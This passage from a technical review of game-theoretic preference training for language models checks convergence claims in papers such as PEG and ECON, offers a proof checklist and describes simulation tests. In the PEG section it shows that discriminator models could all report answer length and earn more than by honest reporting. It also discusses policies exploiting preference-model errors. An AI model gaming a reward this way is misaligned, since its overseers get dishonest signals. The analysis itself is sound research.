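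The case for keeping the penalty starts from errors in that model. Munos and colleagues point out that a preference model may be accurate only for answers like those it learned from, which often come from the reference policy. Further away, training can exploit its mistakes, a problem called over-optimisation. The penalty limits this risk. In a preference game, the earlier bound on the distance from the reference to the regularised equilibrium becomes

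KL(π‖ρ) ≤ (P(π ≻ ρ) − 1/2)/α ≤ 1/(2α).

For α = 0.1, the policy can move at most 5 units of KL from the reference. For α = 0.0025, the default in Nan and colleagues' experiments, the limit is 200, which offers little protection.

The faster 1/n error rate described earlier for learning from recorded games is another reason to keep the penalty. *Beyond Pessimism* proves this rate for one-stage games such as preference games, under the same kind of coverage condition. The last policy from self-play has the same rate, plus an optimisation error that shrinks with further training.

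In Tang and colleagues' experiment, SPPO's score began to fall after the third iteration. A reverse KL penalty mitigated the decline, which they attribute to over-optimisation. On Llama-3, however, Liu and colleagues saw INPO deteriorate quickly after six iterations despite its fixed reference. It stayed stable only when they increased the regularisation about fiftyfold, which also lowered its best performance.

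COMAL removes the fixed reference, yet its Llama-3 model kept its general skills. It scored 77.5 on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, compared with 77.0 before training, while the other trained models scored between 71.5 and 74.0. However, COMAL still penalises movement within each round, and 18 iterations allow only two changes of reference after the start. The result supports resetting the reference a few times, with checks by an outside judge, but it does not show that the policy would stay good if training continued to an unpenalised equilibrium.

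## Checking a claimed convergence proof

Researchers have also claimed convergence to equilibrium for groups of language models that judge each other's answers or solve problems together. A reader can test such a claim by asking these questions in order.

1. Which equilibrium is the target? Look for a fixed reference in the update, not counting a KL term towards the previous policy. Without one, the target is an equilibrium of the original game. With a fixed reference and weight, it is the regularised equilibrium, and a claim about Nash equilibrium needs a further argument.
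2. Does the theorem promise a point or a set? The word "unique" needs a proof. Copying an action or swapping two labels often produces a second equilibrium.
3. Do the policies converge, or the parameters? Convergent parameters give convergent policies if the network is continuous, but the reverse can fail.
4. Is the policy space closed and bounded, and do the policies stay where the divergence is finite? If an assumption holds only in some neighbourhood, the proof must also show that the updates never leave it.
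5. Which iterate does the bound cover? Find the line where the proof passes from a sum over many steps to a single step. A regret bound covers only the average, and a finite weighted sum of gaps may give only a lower limit of zero.
6. Do the step size and penalty fit together? Compare the step with the limit that the contraction needs, such as α/L² for MMD. For decreasing steps, check both sums. An upper bound such as "O(1/t)" also allows 1/t², which shrinks too fast.
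7. Does the game meet the structural assumption? Concavity of each player's payoff in its own policy does not make a game monotone, as the matching game shows. Strong monotonicity is a further step up. With payoff-only feedback, Dong, Wang and Yu (2025), in *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Monotone Games under Bandit Feedback*, prove a rate of T^(−1/4) for monotone games and T^(−1/2) for strongly monotone ones.

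### Peer Elicitation Games

In Peer Elicitation Games (PEG), one language model answers questions and several others, the discriminators, report whether each answer is correct without being given the right answers. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) claim in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* that the discriminators' last policies converge to a truthful Nash equilibrium. "Truthful" means that each discriminator reports its own private judgment, which may be wrong. The details below are from the May 2025 text. The abstract of the conference version repeats the convergence claim.

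For each pair of discriminators, the program splits a batch of tasks into two parts. In each part it counts how often the pair gave each combination of reports, which produces a 2×2 table. The payment is the product of the two tables' determinants, and a discriminator's pay is the sum over its peers. Its policy then follows

π_next ∝ π · exp(η × gradient of its pay).

The algorithm is multiplicative weights, which has no fixed reference, so the target is an exact equilibrium. The theorem uses steps of order t^(−p) with p between 1/2 and 1, which satisfy both classical step-size conditions. According to the theorem, the policies converge to "the unique Nash equilibrium".

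A short calculation shows that the equilibrium is not unique. Suppose discriminator i reports "correct" with probability pᵢ when it believes the answer is correct, and with probability qᵢ when it believes the answer is wrong. Let dᵢ = pᵢ − qᵢ. Chen and colleagues' own lemma on the expected determinant then gives the expected pay

uᵢ = dᵢ² · Sᵢ, with Sᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼdⱼ²,

where the sum runs over the other discriminators and the weights wᵢⱼ ≥ 0 depend on how strongly the private judgments are correlated. Truthful reporting has dᵢ = 1 and maximises pay whatever the others do, as the paper proves. But always reporting the opposite has dᵢ = −1 and earns just as much. With three discriminators, all eight combinations of truthful and reversed reporting are equilibria. The proof mentions such relabelling as an exception, but the convergence theorem ignores it. There are also uninformative equilibria,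 in which every discriminator ignores its own judgment. All payments are then zero, and no discriminator can gain by changing alone.

Chen and colleagues exclude these equilibria by restricting policies to a neighbourhood of the truthful one. The neighbourhood is open, and nothing in the update keeps the policies inside it. Chen and colleagues suggest starting from a model fine-tuned to be truthful, but the method is meant to need no training, and the experiments use models that were not fine-tuned this way.

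Even inside the neighbourhood, the theorem's structural assumption fails. It requires pay to be concave in a discriminator's own policy near the truth, but dᵢ² is convex. Halfway between dᵢ = 1 and dᵢ = 0.8, the pay is 0.81Sᵢ, while the average of the pay at the two ends is 0.82Sᵢ. The game is therefore not monotone near the truthful equilibrium. Giving each question its own report probability does not make the expected pay concave, because it is then a sum of products of these probabilities.

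The rest of the proof has smaller faults.

- It shows that the gradient of a single concave function is monotone, then applies this to the combined gradients of all players.
- It calls the game strictly monotone but uses the inequality for strong monotonicity. Strict monotonicity would be enough with a different argument, since *A Unified Stochastic Approximation Framework for Learning in Games* (2022) derives convergence to Nash equilibrium in all strictly monotone games.
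- It reverses the sign of the key inner product twice, and the two errors cancel.
- It concludes that the distance tends to zero because Σ ηₜ‖πₜ − π*‖² is finite and Σ ηₜ is infinite. That alone gives a lower limit of zero. The proof has already shown that the KL distance converges, however, and adding this fact completes the step.

Part of the conclusion still holds, because a direct argument can replace the faulty assumption. With exact expected payoffs, each update raises the log-odds of pᵢ by 2ηdᵢSᵢ and lowers those of qᵢ by the same amount. So dᵢ moves further from zero at every step, unless it starts at zero, in which case it stays there. No dⱼ² shrinks, so Sᵢ never falls. If Sᵢ starts above zero and the steps have an infinite sum, the log-odds grow in magnitude without limit. A fully mixed discriminator therefore becomes truthful if its reports start out positively related to its judgments,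 and perfectly reversed if they start out negatively related. The argument also covers constant steps, such as the 0.1 used in the experiments, but not noisy payoff estimates.

It also assumes that each discriminator's report depends only on its private judgment. The actual discriminators see the whole question and answer, so they could all report something else, such as whether the answer is long. Suppose half the answers are long, and honest judgments are evenly split and agree 80% of the time. The determinant of the joint probabilities is 0.25 for reports of length and 0.15 for honest reports. The reward grows with the square of the determinant, so reporting length gives 2.8 times the reward of honest reporting, and it is an equilibrium for all of them to do so.

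Chen and colleagues assume that the discriminators' judgments are independent once the correct answer is given. *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* finds that shared pretraining breaks this kind of independence. The regret theorem in the PEG paper cannot make up for this, because low regret alone does not guarantee convergence to truthful reports, as *Peer Prediction For Learning Agents* shows. That paper does prove convergence for a different payment rule, Correlated Agreement, when updates depend only on accumulated rewards.

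In the experiments, the discriminators ran for ten iterations on batches of eight tasks. Their majority vote was 70.7% accurate on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 60.0% for the best baseline. This supports PEG as a way to improve answers, but the experiments did not measure distance from equilibrium.

### From Debate to Equilibrium

*From Debate to Equilibrium* (Xie, Zhou et al., 2025) presents ECON, in which a coordinating language model combines the answers of several others. Each answering model has a small network that chooses its sampling temperature and repetition penalty. The target is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each agent does as well as it can given its beliefs about what the others privately know. The update has no fixed reference, so the target is again the exact equilibrium.

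The policy lemma in appendix C considers projected gradient ascent on an objective J, with steps η₀/√t. It starts from a standard regret bound, which says that the shortfalls J(π*) − J(π_τ) over the first t steps add up to at most a constant times √t. The proof continues with "Dividing by t and taking the limit" and writes

J(π*) − J(πₜ) ≤ (1/t) Σ_τ [J(π*) − J(π_τ)] ≤ C₂/√t.

The regret bound implies the second inequality but not the first. In the earlier example with powers of two, the average gap tends to zero even though the current gap returns to 1 infinitely often.

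The first inequality would hold if J(πₜ) never fell, because the latest shortfall would then be the smallest so far and could not exceed the average. For a fixed J whose gradient has Lipschitz constant L, exact projected gradient ascent with step size at most 1/L never lowers J. The lemma therefore holds for η₀ ≤ 1/L if J is also fixed and concave. The paper lists neither of these conditions on J, and both are doubtful in its setting. J is generally not concave when an agent makes several decisions in a row, and each agent's objective changes as the others learn.

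The running game shows how much the second condition matters. Each player's payoff is linear in its own policy, and each player's average regret falls like 1/√t. But with η₀ = 0.2, projected gradient step t multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 + 0.25/t, so the distance grows until a policy reaches the edge of the simplex. Convergence results for gradient descent do not carry over to games because, as Chasnov, Ratliff and colleagues (2019) explain, the players' combined gradients are not the gradient of one function. Cai and colleagues turn a guarantee for the average iterate into one for the last iterate, but they do so by changing the algorithm so that players play the average.

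The proof of the paper's main regret bound, which is of order N√T/(1 − γ) for N agents, does not need the faulty step. The proof sums the shortfalls again, so for a fixed concave J it could use the original sum directly.

That bound also relies on a second lemma, which states that the error of the estimated action values falls like 1/√t with the same steps η₀/√t. The lemma requires the Robbins–Monro conditions, which these steps violate because their squares add up to infinity. The stated rate is also wrong when feedback is noisy. For example, the only available action might give a reward of 1 or −1 with equal probability, with no future rewards. With steps 1/√t, the variance of the estimate is then about half the step size, so the typical error is about 0.7/t^(1/4). The proof obtains the faster rate by adding a noise term of order η² to the expected absolute error, but that term belongs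 in the recursion for the squared error. With the corrected rate, the same argument would give regret of order T^(3/4), which is still sublinear but weaker than claimed.

Appendix B claims that the parameters converge and infers an equilibrium from this. The proof explicitly assumes that a zero gradient of the training loss means the estimated values are correct, but this does not follow even if the parameters do converge. The policies would form an equilibrium if every agent's values were exact against the others' final policies and every agent acted optimally on those values.

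The existence proof also uses the wrong continuity property, that every best response stays close to some best response when the opponents' policies change slightly. This fails in the running game, where every row policy is a best response at y₁ = 2/5, but only the first action is when y₁ is slightly larger. The fixed-point theorem instead requires that limits of best responses be best responses, which is true for continuous payoffs.

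The performance-difference lemma, which expresses the performance gap between two policies in terms of action values, is correct. The paper's proof treats a change in the distribution of states as negligible, but the standard proof doesn't need this assumption. ECON also beat earlier multi-model methods by an average of 11.2% on six benchmarks, which is evidence that it is more accurate but not that it reaches an equilibrium.

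The follow-up, *DICE*, is more careful. Its corresponding regret result assumes a rate for the per-step error instead of deriving it from an average. It also acknowledges that the existence of an equilibrium does not determine which one the agents reach when there are several.

### Numerical tests on the running game

A short simulation can expose a false claim before anyone finds the faulty line. The running game is useful for this because its equilibria are known: (0.4, 0.4) without a penalty, and (0.489, 0.391) with α = 1 and uniform references. Four quantities are worth plotting, the first three on a logarithmic scale:

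- the KL distance from the regularised equilibrium;
- the KL distance from the Nash equilibrium;
- exploitability;
- the logits, if the program stores them.

The first test should use a case where the answer is certain. With exact payoffs, α = 1 and η = 1/4, the first curve should soon become a straight line that falls by about 30% per step. Halving η should reduce the fall to about 19% per step without changing the limit. If it does not, the program has an error.

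The next step is to run the method, then halve its step size and change the starting point and the reference one at a time. The table shows what common faults look like. The noise example uses payoff-only feedback, the payoffs rescaled to between 0 and 1, and α = 1/3.

| Fault | Curve | Halving the step | Changing the start or reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycling without a penalty, η = 0.1 | KL from Nash roughly doubles every 52 steps near the equilibrium, and exploitability rises in waves | Each circuit takes twice as long, and KL grows about 1.5-fold per circuit | Any other fully mixed start also spirals outwards |
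| Step too large for the penalty, α = 0.1, η = 0.2 | Near the regularised equilibrium, KL grows by 1.7% per step | KL falls by 0.6% per step | A nearby start also moves away |
| Noise floor, η = 0.02 | KL from the regularised equilibrium falls, then fluctuates around 0.014 | The floor falls to about 0.007 | The floor is the same from any fully mixed start |
| Bias plateau, α = 1 | KL from Nash levels off at 0.016, while KL from the regularised equilibrium falls to zero | The plateau stays the same | A new start changes nothing, but using the Nash policies as references removes the plateau |
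| Steps that shrink too fast | All distances level off above zero | They level off higher | The level depends on the start |
| Drifting parameters | KL and exploitability look normal, but the logits keep moving in a straight line | The drift per step halves | The drift continues |

Cycling and too large a step size look alike at first. Repeatedly halving the step size distinguishes them, because a small enough step restores convergence with a KL penalty but never without one. Plotting the error of both the average and current policies also helps, since a falling error for the average policy and a rising one for the current policy is a sign of cycling.

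Noise and bias can each make the KL divergence from Nash level off, and they often occur together. Using exact payoffs removes only the noise. If the divergence still levels off, halving α shows whether the penalty is responsible. For example, reducing α from 1 to 0.5 lowers the plateau from 0.016 to 0.006 and exploitability from 0.195 to 0.139.

If the logits drift, subtracting each player's mean logit before plotting removes any drift that doesn't affect the policy. If the centred logits settle, the policy has settled too, but if they still grow, the policy may be approaching the edge of the simplex.

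The running game has a single, fully mixed Nash equilibrium, so it cannot reveal every fault. The version with the safe action tests convergence to a set. The smallest KL distance to the set should tend to zero, and a separate plot of the policy shows whether it settles on one equilibrium. The matching game tests whether a proof relies on an unstated assumption of monotonicity. With α = 1/4 and uniform references, runs that start on opposite sides of the uniform policy reach different equilibria, which rules out any claim of convergence to a unique equilibrium from every start.
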